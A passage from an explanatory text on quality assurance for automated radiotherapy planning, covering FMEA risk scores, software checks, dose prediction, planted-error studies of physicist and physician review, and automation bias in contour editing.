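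Three physicists agreed on three scores from 1 to 10 for each cause: how often it occurs (O), how severe the result would be (S) and how likely it is to go undetected (D). The product is the risk priority number:

risk priority number = O × S × D

The top item was a misidentified isocentre, caused by objects such as wires that look like the three markers on the scan. It scored 7 for occurrence, 9 for severity and 8 for going undetected, which multiply to 504. This error moves all four beams, so part of the tumour could receive less than the full dose.

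Kisling and colleagues then rescored everything with the RPA's own checks included. One of these checks finds the isocentre again by a different method and flags the plan for a person if the two results disagree. The plan document also guides staff through a manual check of the isocentre. Neither check makes the failure rarer or less harmful, so O and S stay the same and only D falls, from 8 to 5. The new score is 7 × 9 × 5 = 315.

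| Failure | Cause | Without the RPA's checks | With them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Isocentre misidentified | Other markers on the scan | 7 × 9 × 8 = 504 | 7 × 9 × 5 = 315 |
| Isocentre misidentified | Algorithm error | 4 × 9 × 8 = 288 | 4 × 9 × 4 = 144 |
| Beam edges in the wrong place | Algorithm error | 10 × 7 × 6 = 420 | 10 × 7 × 4 = 280 |
| No comprehensive physician review | Human error | 3 × 10 × 10 = 300 | 300 |
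| Prescription wrongly left at its default | Human error | 4 × 9 × 7 = 252 | 252 |

Across all 113 causes, the mean score fell from 91 to 68, and the number of causes scoring 200 or more fell from 15 to 7. The isocentre still had the highest score because a stray wire can cause errors in both methods. The first method searches for bright objects near the skin, and the second searches for bright objects that form a triangle. The second method helps more when only the first algorithm is at fault, and the score for that cause halves.

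### The two scores that software could not lower

The RPA can record that a physician clicked "approve", but not whether the physician examined the plan. Kisling and colleagues gave this failure the maximum D of 10, because the RPA records hurried and careful approvals the same way. Software could log how long the document stayed open, which would catch a physician who approved it after five seconds, but not one who kept it open for five minutes without paying attention.

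If no physician reviews any plan, this failure happens every time, so its occurrence score rises from 3 to 10 and its total from 300 to the maximum of 1,000. The total doesn't measure harm, since most unreviewed plans may be good. The other scores also depend on human review, because Kisling and colleagues estimated how likely each failure was to go undetected assuming the clinic followed accreditation rules, including a physics review. The drop from 91 to 68 is therefore the expected benefit of adding software checks to human review, and it isn't evidence that the checks would be enough alone.

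The prescription error occurs when an oncologist means to change the usual prescription but forgets. The order then contains the most common dose for that kind of patient, so it passes any test for unusual values and the software copies it into the plan. The opposite error, in which someone wrongly changes the default, scored only 162, partly because an unusual number is easier to spot. Software would need a second record of what the oncologist intended, such as a consultation note, to catch a default left in place by mistake.

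### What the scores leave uncertain

All these numbers are estimates by experts from the group that built the RPA. To calculate the new D scores, they judged whether each check would leave 20%, 50% or 80% of the failures undetected. The developers therefore expected this improvement but had not measured it. Kisling and colleagues acknowledged that the method is subjective and planned to update the scores as the RPA came into use.

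Multiplying the scores can also rank a severe failure below a milder one. With the RPA's checks in place, positioning the patient badly for the scan scored 6 × 4 × 7 = 168, while entering the wrong name or ID at the scan scored only 1 × 10 × 9 = 90, even though it could give a patient someone else's treatment. *Process failure mode and effects analysis for external beam radiotherapy* (Kornek and Bert, 2024) replaces the product with a priority based on a weighted sum. A hospital can also review every failure with a severity of 9 or 10, whatever its total score. Kisling and colleagues list 22 of these.

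For algorithm errors, Kisling and colleagues had some data from about 500 test scans. A fault that appeared twice got an occurrence score of 6. Most of the failures on the list never appeared, so the team estimated their frequency from its knowledge of the software. But 500 scans are too few to measure how often rare faults occur. A fault that affects one scan in 300 would also deserve a 6, yet it has about a 19% chance of not appearing in 500 scans. The team gave an occurrence score of 1 to the failure in which the software sets a different prescription from the one ordered, for a total of 1 × 10 × 5 = 50. With a 6, the total would be 300, the same as for a missing physician review. A low score was reasonable because software can easily copy a number, but the test scans alone could not justify it.

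The list also contains only failures that somebody imagined. When MD Anderson planted errors in RPA plans, volunteers working from a checklist missed that one plan had three beams instead of four because the checklist had no item for the number of beams. Automatic checks can likewise miss errors that nobody thought to check for.

Later analyses agree that much of the risk arises where people interact with the software. *Clinical adoption of deep learning target auto-segmentation for radiation therapy* describes a study by Nealon and colleagues in which the largest group of 290 failure modes concerned editing, reviewing and uploading outlines. According to Baroudi and colleagues, the participants used the results to change the software's interface, its checks and the staff training. In *Multicentre prospective risk analysis of a fully automated radiotherapy workflow*, De Kerf, Barragán-Montero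 and colleagues (2025) also rated these interactions as riskier. They worried mainly that staff would misjudge the software's output for patients it was poorly suited to, and that planning skills would decline.

These are also opinions, and a hospital should compare them with its incident reports. In the UK, *Safer radiotherapy biennual report 9* found that equipment and IT failures contributed to 17.0% of reported events in 2025, up from 10.3% in 2021. Many of the additional reports concern repeated imaging after equipment faults rather than planning.

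### Second algorithms and expected ranges

The RPA uses a second algorithm to repeat several steps, including outlining the body and shaping the beams. Repeating a step is most useful when the second method uses different information from the first. For example, to confirm that a scan shows the right part of the body, the RPA reads the label stored with the images and also matches the images to a full-body scan. If someone has labelled a pelvis scan as a head scan, the matching should still identify a pelvis, which conflicts with the label.

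The RPA also checks that the size of each beam falls within the range seen in earlier patients and that the collimator, the part of the treatment head that shapes the beam, is at an angle of zero. These tests are easy to run and catch absurd values. They can't catch a value that is wrong for this patient but would be right for another. A narrower range would let fewer errors through but raise more false alarms, and a wider one would do the opposite.

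### Calculating the dose again

A good plan needs an accurate dose calculation, and hospitals have often got this calculation wrong. *Quality Assurance for Clinical Trials* reports an audit in which 763 institutions were sent a phantom (a model of a patient's head and neck with detectors inside) between 2001 and 2011. Each institution scanned the phantom, made an IMRT plan and delivered it. Only 929 of 1,139 deliveries (82%) matched the plan to within 7% in dose and 4 mm in position. With a 5% dose tolerance, 69% would have matched. The pass rate rose from about 69% to 91% over the period.

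The planning system was often at fault. *Survey results of 3D‐CRT and IMRT quality assurance practice* cites an analysis that found calculation errors in 68% of the phantoms that failed and 17% of those that passed. A refinement loop can't detect this kind of error, because it uses only the doses the planning system calculates. If the system underestimates the dose to the spinal cord by 6%, every round of the loop will use that underestimate.

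An independent dose calculation uses separate software to recompute the dose from the finished machine settings. The RPA uses the commercial program Mobius3D for this. The alternative is to deliver the plan to a phantom and measure the dose, which takes time on the treatment machine. According to *Cross verification of independent dose recalculation*, phantom measurements may also miss errors in the dose calculation or in the transfer of the plan. One reason is that a phantom made of water-like material is much simpler than a patient, whose lungs and bones make the dose harder to calculate.

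The second program needs its own model of the treatment machine. If physicists fit both models to the same faulty measurements, the two doses will match and both will be wrong. Even a perfect recalculation confirms only that the machine settings produce the stated dose, so it would not catch a wrong prescription.

### Scripts that compare the plan with the records

Many planning errors are mismatches, such as two beams aimed at different isocentres or a plan made on an old scan, and hospitals have written scripts to check for them. *Combining automatic plan integrity check (APIC) with standard plan document* (Xia, LaHurd and colleagues, 2020) describes a script at the Cleveland Clinic that grew from 15 checks to 27 as staff discovered new kinds of error. For example, a planner could accidentally change the unit of a density setting and distort the dose calculation, so the group added a check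 for the unit.

From 2013 to 2018, staff reported 272 planning errors that therapists had found after the planners and physicists had finished. The rate fell from 3.4% of plans in the two years before the script to 1.5% in the four years after it. The rate of errors in the two most serious categories, which could harm a patient, fell from 0.6% to 0.1%. The script probably doesn't account for the whole drop, because reporting was voluntary, the department also standardised its plan documents and used checklists, and the rate had already fallen from 3.8% to 3.1% before the script was introduced.

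The yearly figures also show that checks need maintenance. Reported errors fell to 18 in 2016 but rose to 46 in 2017, when the department replaced five of its six treatment machines and had to write new rules. Reported errors then fell to 33 in 2018.

In *Optimizing efficiency and safety in external beam radiotherapy*, Liu, Bush and colleagues (2019) listed 101 items in Stanford University's physics review and judged 42 of them suitable for full or partial automation. Their script grew from 24 checks in January 2018 to 89 over nine months. Reported planning errors fell from 16.1% of plans to 4.1%, and mismatches between plan and prescription fell by 82.7%.

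Because these reports were voluntary too, the group also looked at the script's own records. Between a planner's first and last run on a plan, the share of failed checks dropped from 13.3% to 4.5%, so planners were correcting errors in response to the warnings. In a small trial, physicists found five errors in the ten plans prepared without the script and one error in the ten prepared with it. The script also cut the average time for a physics review from 21.7 to 11.1 minutes.

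Error rates from different departments are hard to compare. Stanford's 16.1% is much higher than Cleveland's 3.4%, partly because Stanford also counted errors that physicists caught. Semeniuk and Wroe (2026), in *Development and evaluation of an automated report‐based chart checking tool*, found at least one error in 48.6% of 463 plans before physics review, though most of the errors were minor. Adding a check that the scheduled imaging matched the prescription raised the rate from about 25% to about 55%. An error count depends on what the software looks for, so a plan with no flags may still contain errors that the software doesn't check for.

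The same tool found errors in 37.1% of 159 other plans that physicists had already approved, again mostly in imaging, labels and similar details. Software is better suited than people to comparing dozens of settings line by line. But many of the errors in these studies came from people copying numbers or naming beams, which a fully automated planner does itself. The scripts may therefore prevent fewer errors in automated plans than they did in manual ones. Stanford's group also left the target outlines, which had one of the highest severity scores, to other physicians.

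A script can also fail to run. At the Cleveland Clinic, the plan document records whether the planner ran the script, and a physicist returns the plan if the result is missing. A hospital with no physicist at this step would have to program the software to treat a missing result as a failure. It would also need someone to review warnings that may be harmless, such as one about two isocentres in a plan designed to have two.

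### Predicting what dose was achievable

None of these checks shows whether a correctly prepared plan could have been better. Gronberg, Beadle and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning-Based Dose Prediction for Automated, Individualized Quality Assurance*, tested a neural network for this purpose in head and neck cancer. It predicts what a good dose distribution would be from the patient's scan, outlines and prescription. Software then compares the prediction with the actual plan and flags an organ if, in the prediction, its dose is at least 2 Gy lower or at least 3% less of it receives a given dose.

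The researchers compared the software's flags with the opinions of three oncologists on 14 clinical plans. The oncologists flagged 47 organs between them. As mentioned earlier, 83% of these organs were flagged by only one oncologist. This low agreement arose partly because one oncologist flagged 38 organs, while the other two flagged 9 and 6. Even if those two had flagged only organs that the first also flagged, at least 23 of the 38 would have had a single flag. The software flagged 63 organs, including 30 of the oncologists' 47.

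The 33 extra flags could be false alarms or improvements that all three oncologists missed. In one plan, the software predicted that the mouth could receive less dose if the planner relaxed an overly strict goal for the brainstem. To find out which flags were right, someone would have to re-plan the patients and see whether the lower doses were achievable.

The software found only 4 of the 14 cases in which oncologists had flagged the oesophagus or brainstem, compared with 79% for other organs. On average, it predicted a mean oesophagus dose 5.3 Gy higher than the clinical plans delivered. Gronberg and colleagues had trained the network on plans made with RapidPlan, which did not spare the oesophagus well, so the network learned to predict higher doses there.

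A hospital that used RapidPlan for planning and this network for checking would therefore have poor protection against too much dose to the oesophagus. Using RapidPlan as the checker has a similar problem. In *Knowledge‐based planning for the radiation therapy treatment plan quality assurance*, it missed 23 of 63 structures that physicians had flagged. One physician objected to high doses in the jaw. RapidPlan treated them as acceptable because the target volumes in its training plans sometimes included part of the jaw.

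A checker can be much simpler than the planner. *Quality assurance for deep learning-based proton therapy planning in routine clinical use* (van Bruggen, Brinkman-Akker and colleagues, 2026) describes how a neural network was used to plan treatment for 78 patients with throat cancer in Groningen. A linear regression checked the organ doses using only how much of each organ overlapped the targets. The regression can't inherit biases from the network's training plans, though it uses the same outlines as the network. Its predictions correlated almost perfectly with the final doses (0.96 to 1.00), but planners had used the predictions as goals, so the correlation doesn't show how well the regression would catch a bad plan.

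As a further safeguard, the Groningen group had a planner make a complete plan by hand for every fifth patient and compared it with the automated one. This would soon expose a fault that affected every automated plan, but a fault affecting one plan in 50 would coincide with a manual plan only once in every 250 patients on average, or once in more than seven years at Groningen's rate.

Hospitals already use dose prediction. *Automated prospective quality assurance of tumor segmentation* reports on a prostate cancer trial in 11 Dutch and Belgian centres, where a model predicted how much extra dose each tumour could receive. The trial's quality team recommended a new plan for 10 of 134 patients.

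### Language models as evaluators

*An Automated Retrieval-Augmented Generation LLaMA-4 109B-based System for Evaluating Radiotherapy Treatment Plans*, which a Mayo Clinic group presented in September 2025, describes the system mentioned earlier that ranks plans by percentile. A language model calls on conventional programs to find similar past plans and list any broken dose limits, then summarises the results in plain language. The summaries agreed completely with the programs' output for all 62 test plans.

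This result shows that the model copied the numbers correctly, but the programs had done the checking. No clinician has yet tested whether the evaluations are right. The system's accurate percentile estimates are also less impressive than they look, because a plan's true percentile depends on its average dose score, and the system starts by looking up past plans with nearly the same score.

A language model would add more if it read what the other checks can't, such as the consultation note with the intended prescription. It could then catch a default wrongly left unchanged, the error that stayed at 252 in Kisling's analysis. Hospitals should choose the model carefully, though, because language models now tune plans too, and two related models may misread an ambiguous instruction in the same way. One of the planners in *Applications of Large Language Models in Radiation Oncology* runs on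 LLaMA-3.2, an earlier model from the same family as the Mayo evaluator.

### Why a check needs its own information

A check that shares inputs or goals with the planning software repeats its mistakes. Suppose the software makes bad plans for 1,000 of every 100,000 patients, and a check misses one bad plan in ten. If the two fail independently, 100 bad plans get past the check. But if half of the bad plans come from a wrong input that the check also uses, it passes all 500 of those and 50 of the others, for a total of 550. Adding a second check with the same weakness would only reduce the total to 505, compared with 10 if both checks were fully independent.

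The RPA's developers have since shown how this happens in practice in *Can physics review catch prescription and PTV margin errors* (Court, Douglas and colleagues, 2026), using a prototype of the RPA that outlines and plans prostate cancer treatment. For four patients, they deliberately entered a PTV margin of 3 mm. The correct margin was 4 mm at the back of the prostate, 6 mm elsewhere around it, and 5 mm around the lymph nodes. The software drew targets that were too small, and its plans met the dose goals for those targets. On the correct targets, the median D98% for the prostate was 56.2 Gy instead of 59.0 Gy, below the required 57 Gy. For the nodes, it was 41.8 Gy instead of 44.9 Gy, below the required 44.65 Gy.

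Most of the checks described so far would pass these plans. A second algorithm that drew the PTV from the same entry would produce the same small target. The entry form's limits allowed 3 mm. An independent dose calculation would confirm the dose, and a scorecard would show good coverage. A dose-prediction network receives the target outlines as an input, so it would predict the low organ doses that go with a small target. Physicists did not reliably spot the margins either.

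Software could catch this error by redrawing the PTV from the CTV with the department's written margins instead of the number someone typed. The check would need a tolerance, because planning systems draw margins slightly differently. Court and colleagues consider it reasonable to expect agreement within 1 mm. With that tolerance, the check would flag the 3 mm shortfall around most of the prostate but might miss the 1 mm shortfall at the back. Court and colleagues would rather prevent the error, and are changing the RPA to fill in each hospital's usual margins and warn anyone who alters them.

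Goals need the same separation, as with the measures that an auditor keeps out of the refinement loop. For each serious failure, a hospital should therefore look for a source of information that the planning software did not use:

| Error | What a check could use |
|---|---|
| Wrong margin entered | The department's written margins and the CTV |
| Wrong prescription entered | The oncologist's consultation note |
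| Wrong scan selected | The date and time of the planning appointment |
| Organ outline missing or cut short | A list of required organs and their usual sizes |
| Earlier radiotherapy left out | Treatment records, including those from other hospitals |

These sources can also be wrong or out of date, so a disagreement shows only that someone should look at the plan. Sometimes there is no second source. If nobody has recorded a patient's lung disease, for example, only someone who knows the patient can catch the error.

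## Measuring what human review catches

Automatic checks miss errors that nobody thought to program for, so hospitals also have people review every finished plan. Before dropping one of these reviews, a hospital needs to know how many serious errors would then reach patients. Suppose a physicist finds 60 errors that the therapists would have found the next day and five that everyone else would have missed. Catching the 60 early saves some rework, but only the five would have reached patients. Most published figures count everything that a review catches or could catch, which is a much larger number.

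### What physics review could catch and what it does catch

The best-known figures come from *Quality control quantification (QCQ)*, a 2012 paper by Ford, Terezakis and colleagues. They collected 4,407 incident reports that staff at two academic clinics had filed voluntarily between 2007 and 2010. None of the incidents had harmed a patient. The researchers took the 292 with the greatest potential for harm and judged which of 15 common checks could have detected each one. Physics review could have detected 63%, and no other single check reached 50%. Seven checks together could have detected 97%. The most effective combination included physics review, physician review, the therapists' pause to confirm details before treatment, and a measurement of the radiation that passes through the patient.

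These percentages assume that staff carry out every check perfectly, so 63% is an upper limit on the catch rate. The reports also cover only errors that somebody noticed, so the 292 exclude any that went undetected.

In *The effectiveness of pretreatment physics plan review for detecting errors in radiation therapy*, Gopan, Zeng and colleagues (2016) reported 356 potentially severe or critical near misses that began before physics review at one institution. The review detected or could have detected 180 of them (51%). Of those, 125 went through physics review, and physicists caught 47 of the 125 (38%). If the same rate applied at Ford's clinics, physics review would have caught about 24% of the serious errors (0.38 × 63%). The true rate could be higher, because a physicist who spots a mistake and asks the planner to fix it may never file a report.

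Planting errors avoids the dependence on voluntary reports. For *Utilizing simulated errors in radiotherapy plans* (Gopan, Smith and colleagues, 2018), eight physicists reviewed six mock patient charts containing 17 errors, which the researchers had chosen from real incidents for their frequency and severity. The physicists detected an error on 67% of the 113 occasions when they could have done so, with a 95% confidence interval of 58% to 75%. The rate varied greatly by type of error:

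| Planted error | Detected |
|---|---|
| Wrong isocentre in the reference image used to position the patient | 93% |
| Planned dose different from the prescribed dose | 92% |
| Invalid quality-assurance result | 85% |
| Isocentre in the wrong place in the planning system | 38% |
| Plan made on the wrong CT scan | 0% |

The 67% average is therefore a poor guide to how often reviewers catch any particular error. Software that compares the scan date with the date of the planning appointment should catch the last error more often than these physicists did.

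### Planted errors in automated plans

The first tests with automated plans gave similar results. In *Development and validation of a checklist for use with automatically generated radiotherapy plans*, Nealon, Court and colleagues (2022) gave eight physicists at MD Anderson ten plans each from the RPA. Five of the ten contained an error, such as treating the wrong side or scaling the dose too high or too low. The physicists found 27 of the 40 errors (68%). After a two-week break, they reviewed ten new plans with a 90-item checklist and found 35 of 40 (88%). By then they also had more practice with the RPA's reports, which may explain some of the improvement.

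A second test avoided this problem by randomly assigning 14 physics residents to work with or without a shorter, 18-item checklist. Residents with the checklist found 21 of 30 errors (70%) and those without it found 21 of 40 (53%), a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.08). Some residents in the checklist group dropped out, and if they were the less careful ones, the true benefit is smaller.

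The residents did worst on a plan whose CTV coverage didn't match the intended prescription. None of the eight without the checklist noticed, and only one of the six with it did. Half of the experienced physicists found this kind of error unaided, and all found it with the checklist.

These tests probably overstate how well reviewers catch errors, because reviewers soon learn to expect an error when half the plans contain one. In practice, serious errors are rare by the time a plan reaches the last people who check it. At the Cleveland Clinic, therapists reported a potentially harmful error in only about one plan in 1,000 after Xia, LaHurd and colleagues introduced their checking script. The American Association of Physicists in Medicine (AAPM, 2024) describes training with simulated errors as a way for physicists to practise on problems they seldom see.

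Physicians, too, seem to catch more errors when they expect them. In *A blinded, prospective study of error detection during physician chart rounds in radiation oncology* (Talcott, Lincoln and Kelly, 2020), researchers inserted flawed plans into the meetings where physicians review each other's cases. The physicians caught 33% of the errors in the first five weeks and 73% in the next four, when more of them had learned about the study.

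*Hazard testing to reduce risk in the development of automated planning tools* (Nealon, Douglas and colleagues, 2023) tested the steps at which people approve the RPA's inputs. Participants were told only that they were evaluating the software's usability. Five radiation therapists each reviewed 15 CT scans with three planted errors, and together they caught 87% of the errors. One therapist pointed out all three problems aloud, then got distracted and approved the scans anyway.

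Four radiation oncology residents compared plan orders with prescriptions and caught six of eight errors. Two of them missed that an order listed the wrong lymph node regions for a head and neck patient. They complained that the form packed the regions into one dense list, so the developers listed the left and right sides of the neck separately. Five new residents then caught all ten errors. The difference could be chance because the groups were so small, but all five preferred the new form.

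Medical physicists had to upload and approve the final outlines. Nealon and colleagues had deleted ten slices from a cervical cancer patient's CTV, leaving gaps that anyone scrolling through the scan could see. The first session exposed a software bug, so the researchers fixed it and started again with three other physicists. All three missed the gaps, although on average they rated their confidence in using the RPA at 4 out of 5. Several participants said they saw the upload as a way to move the plan along and did not feel comfortable questioning a physician's outlines. The researchers concluded that clinics should not rely on this step to check outlines, and that the oncologist must check them before approving the plan.

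### The margin errors that physicists could not confirm

Court and colleagues tested whether physicists would catch the wrong PTV margin described in the previous section, which could pass most automatic checks. A prototype of the RPA planned treatment for 20 prostate cancer patients, ten of whom had unusual anatomy. The researchers entered wrong information for five of the 20. Four of those five plans had a margin of 3 mm in every direction and two had a prescription of 66 Gy instead of 60 Gy, including one plan with both errors.

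Five physicists from one institution, with three months to ten years of experience, reviewed all 20 plans in an ordinary planning system. They had the department's written prescriptions and margins but not the form showing what someone had entered, because the researchers assumed a busy reviewer might not look at it. The researchers also told them to assume that a physician had already reviewed each plan.

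Court and colleagues report that the physicists found 80% of the wrong prescriptions and never flagged a correct one. But their breakdown has four of the five physicists finding the error in the first ten plans and three of the five in the second ten, which averages 70% if each set contained one wrong prescription, as the paper's list of plans indicates. At either rate, physicists are fairly good at checking a planned dose against the written prescription.

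They were much worse at judging margins. Two physicists never commented on them and so missed all four errors. The other three found every error but also flagged many correct plans. Their specificity, the share of correct plans that a reviewer leaves unflagged, was 13%, 31% and 63%. Sixteen plans had correct margins, so these percentages correspond to the following counts. The last column gives the chance that someone who flagged the same number of plans at random would have included all four errors:

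| Physicist's specificity | Wrong margins flagged | Correct margins flagged | Chance of finding all four by guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 4 of 4 | 14 of 16 | 63% |
| 31% | 4 of 4 | 11 of 16 | 28% |
| 63% | 4 of 4 | 6 of 16 | 4% |

Only the last physicist clearly did better than guessing. False alarms would be a bigger problem in a real clinic, because far fewer than one plan in five would have a wrong margin. If one plan in 100 did, these three physicists would on average raise about 64 false alarms for every real error, and a department would soon stop investigating the alarms.

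The physicists explained that margins are hard to measure because they extend in three dimensions around structures that are sometimes small. Two measured them with the planning system's ruler. The third redrew the margins, but small differences between planning systems can make a correct PTV look wrong.

Court and colleagues tried two aids. In the second ten plans, the researchers named each PTV to show whether its margin was standard. False alarms fell from 18 to 13 out of a possible 24, but the physicists didn't seem to pay much attention to the names, and the researchers concluded that the names had made no difference. The researchers then added a reference outline 5 mm outside the CTV to the first ten plans and asked for another review, but this didn't improve specificity either. A correct prostate PTV would not have matched the reference, because the written margin was 4 mm at the back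 and 6 mm elsewhere, so the physicists had to distinguish a harmless mismatch of 1 mm from a harmful one of 2 mm.

Nothing else in the flawed plans would have alerted the reviewers, because the plans met their dose goals on the PTV as drawn. Besides the prostate and lymph nodes, the wrong margin left the seminal vesicles, two glands behind the prostate, short of dose. The seminal vesicles' median D98% on the correct PTV fell from 46.2 Gy to 43.6 Gy, below the required 44.65 Gy.

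Court and the participants proposed six remedies, roughly in order of how well they expected them to work. The first two are the default margins and warnings that the developers are adding to the RPA. The next four are a checklist of high-risk items for reviewers, software that checks the margins in the hospital's own planning system, training that sets realistic expectations of what a reviewer can see, and warnings in the user guide.

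The study did not test any of these. The low ranking of training and user guides makes sense, since only 29% of the residents in the 2022 checklist study said they had gone through all the training material. Software verification arguably belongs higher on the list, because if someone sets the wrong default margin for a hospital, every patient gets it and nobody sees a warning.

The study had only five reviewers and five flawed plans, all for prostate cancer, so it can't give precise detection rates. Court and colleagues argue that a larger study would be unlikely to change the conclusion that margin review is unreliable. That seems right for the methods these physicists used. But the study did not test oncologists or therapists, so it can't show whether they would have caught the errors.

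### What removing one review would cost

Ford's figures allow a rough estimate of the cost. Suppose that 100 serious errors occur and all the checks together stop 97, so that three reach patients. Suppose also that physics review catches 63% of errors and that the layers are independent, meaning that an error missed by the other layers is no harder for the physicist to spot. If the other layers alone would miss x errors, then

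0.37x = 3

and x is about 8. Removing physics review would therefore let through five more errors, because the other layers would catch 58 of the 63 that the physicists had been catching.

The result depends almost entirely on how much the layers overlap:

| Overlap between physics review and the other layers | Errors reaching patients with physics review | Errors reaching patients without it |
|---|---|---|
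| The others catch everything the physicists catch | 3 | 3 |
| The layers are independent | 3 | 8 |
| The others catch nothing the physicists catch | 3 | 66 |

So a review's own detection rate is a poor guide to how many more errors would go undetected without it. Ford and colleagues judged that an average of 4.0 checks could have detected each serious incident, which makes the case in the last row very unlikely. But that average is still compatible with a sizeable group of errors that only a physicist could have found.

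Ford's results also suggest that the checks are not independent and that some errors get past all of them. Detection reached 97% with seven checks, and the other eight added nothing. If each of those eight had independently caught 20% of the remaining errors, they would have cut the share of errors reaching patients from 3% to about 0.5%.

One reason is that reviewers look at the same information. With a 3 mm margin, the oncologist and the physicist both see good coverage of the PTV, and the therapists can then position the patient perfectly for a plan that underdoses the edge of the prostate. Another reason is that reviewers rely on each other. The physicists who missed the gaps in the CTV considered target outlines the physicians' responsibility. An oncologist who expects a physicist to look for technical faults may likewise check for them less carefully.

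When reviewers miss errors they could have caught, removing a check lets more errors through. Suppose four independent checks could each detect the same 100 errors, but each catches only 38% of them, the rate from Gopan's near misses. About 15 errors get past all four checks (0.62⁴) and about 24 get past three, so removing one check lets through nine more. At the 67% rate from the mock charts, removing one check raises the number of missed errors only from about one to four. Both calculations apply a rate measured for physics review to every check, so they show only how much the effect of removing a check depends on how well people perform.

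Automated planning prevents some of the copying errors that physicists catch best, but wrong margins and faulty target outlines remain, and reviewers have often missed those.

A hospital could measure how much the physicists' review overlaps with its other checks. For a few months, physicists would record the errors they found without telling anyone, while the other staff completed their own checks and recorded theirs. Someone would compare the two lists before each patient's first treatment and correct any error on either. Removing the physicists' review would let through the errors that only they had found. Because serious errors are rare, most hospitals would also have to plant some.

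### Do reviewers defer to the software?

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a computer's recommendation despite evidence against it. In a study of computerised diagnosis cited by Baroudi and colleagues, clinicians abandoned their own correct decision for the computer's wrong one in 6% of cases. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a larger effect in an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of the images correctly when the suggestion was right but 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the rate fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. These gaps overstate the harm compared with reading unaided, because correct suggestions also helped readers.

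The most direct evidence from radiotherapy concerns outlines. *Do AI-based contouring algorithms influence physicians* (Guberina, Khouya and colleagues, 2026) studied bladder cancer radiotherapy in which software redraws the target on the day of treatment, because the bladder changes shape. Thirteen physicians in Essen corrected outlines from different algorithms without knowing which had drawn each one. The researchers selected 13 places where the outlines from two algorithms differed by more than 5 mm, and used nearby anatomical landmarks to establish the correct position.

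The physicians did not fully correct the outlines. In 151 of 169 comparisons (89%), the outline that started further from the correct position was still further away after correction. On average, about 70% of the original error remained, so an outline that started 10 mm off would end up about 7 mm off. The share remaining ranged from 43% for the most effective physician to 100% for the least effective. Physicians with more than two years of contouring experience did somewhat better than those with less.

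The physicians did notice the difference, since they made the larger correction to the worse outline in 119 of the 169 comparisons, but they didn't move it far enough. Some may have been unsure where the true edge lay, so the undercorrection may reflect the limits of the images as much as deference to the software. The researchers also chose places with large disagreements, so the results don't describe a typical outline. After correction, 23% of the small volumes in question would still have received too little dose with a 3 mm PTV margin, and 8% with a 7 mm margin.

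The Essen study did not include outlines drawn from scratch, but Arjmandi, Sebzari and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical validation of AI‐assisted contouring in prostate radiation therapy treatment planning*, made that comparison. Two oncologists, each with more than ten years of experience, outlined the prostate and nearby organs by hand and later edited outlines drawn by commercial software. The researchers compared the results with a reference agreed by three experts, using the Dice coefficient, a measure of overlap that runs from 0 for none to 1 for a perfect match:

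| CTV outline | First oncologist | Second oncologist |
|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Software, then edited by the oncologist | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Drawn by hand | 0.85 | 0.83 |

Both oncologists improved the software's CTV outline by editing it, but their edited outlines were still less accurate than the ones they drew manually. For the bladder, the edited outlines were at least as good as the manual ones. The overlap between the two oncologists' CTVs rose from 0.78 with manual outlines to 0.89 with edited ones, so a hospital that treated closer agreement between reviewers as a sign of quality would have drawn the wrong conclusion.

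Arjmandi and colleagues point out that the oncologists may have consciously decided the edited outlines were good enough. That would be a reasonable use of time if the differences didn't matter clinically, and interviews could help distinguish such a decision from bias. For someone deciding whether to rely on review, the effect is the same in both cases, because the final outline depends on the software even after an expert has corrected it.

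These experiments tested outlines and images, not the approval of finished plans. To test approval directly, researchers could give reviewers the same flawed plan, labelled as either a colleague's work or a computer's, and compare how often they catch the fault.

### Can a nominal review be worse than none?

If reviewers mostly accept the software's plans, their signatures may do harm by giving everyone else false confidence. A hospital might also put off buying an automatic check because it believes a person already does the job. A reviewer who raises many false alarms can also cause new errors, for instance by having someone "correct" a margin that was right.

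Whether a weak review does more harm than good depends on how much the other staff relax. If a review catches a share c of the errors that the other layers miss, it makes patients less safe only if its existence multiplies the number of errors those layers miss by more than

1 / (1 − c)

Suppose the other layers would miss 8 errors in 100 if the people working in them knew that no physicist would look. Adding a nominal review that catches 10% of what those layers miss would let more errors through than having no review if the layers then missed more than about 9 in 100. For a review that catches 63%, they would have to miss more than about 22. A small loss of vigilance could therefore outweigh the benefit of a nominal review, but not of a good one. None of the experiments above measured how much people relax when they know that someone else will check, so the objection is plausible but unproven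 for now.

The bladder study gives some evidence against removing review of target outlines. Although the physicians were biased, they removed about 30% of the error on average. *Minimizing human interference in an online fully automated daily adaptive radiotherapy workflow* tested daily bladder treatment without manual corrections and found it promising, but inadequate for more complex treatments that give part of the bladder an extra dose. It concluded that manual checks were still important to prevent underdosing of the target.

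The case for dropping universal review is stronger for healthy organs that software outlines reliably. *Gross failure rates and failure modes for a commercial AI‐based auto‐segmentation algorithm* argues against having experts inspect every such outline for gross failures, which are so rare that a person may well miss them. It recommends matching the amount of checking to the risk.

A hospital can apply the same reasoning to each item on a reviewer's list. For PTV margins, two of Court's physicists provided no protection and two others did little better than guessing, so a hospital would lose little by replacing their check with software that redraws the margin. The hospital would still need to tell the oncologists and therapists that physicists no longer check margins, because some of them may have been relying on that check.

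## Testing automated plans in the clinic

Tests with planted errors show which faults a reviewer can miss, but not how often software makes a faulty plan for a real patient. Clinical studies give a better estimate of that, though they vary greatly in strength. The weakest compare doses on past patients. In stronger ones, clinicians judge plans without knowing who made them, or the software makes plans for current patients without affecting their care. Studies in which patients receive the automated plans are stronger still. The best evidence would come from following those patients for years to see whether the cancer returned and what side effects they had.

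### Dose comparisons on past patients

In a retrospective dose comparison, software makes a new plan for a patient who has already been treated, and researchers compare it with the plan the patient received. This can show that the software meets the same dose goals as a planner. *A rule‐based, feedback‐driven framework for fully automated prostate VMAT planning*, for example, compares a script's plans with the approved manual plans of 50 prostate cancer patients. The researchers left out patients whose bowel touched the prostate because those cases need a different script. The results would apply to a clinic only if it identified such patients and didn't use this script for them.

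It is also unclear how closely an automated plan must match the manual one. *A fully automated machine-learning-based workflow for radiation treatment planning in prostate cancer* describes its plans as clinically feasible and within the variation between investigators. Manual plans vary widely between planners, so an automated plan could fall within that range and still be as poor as the worst manual one.

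### Blinded reviews

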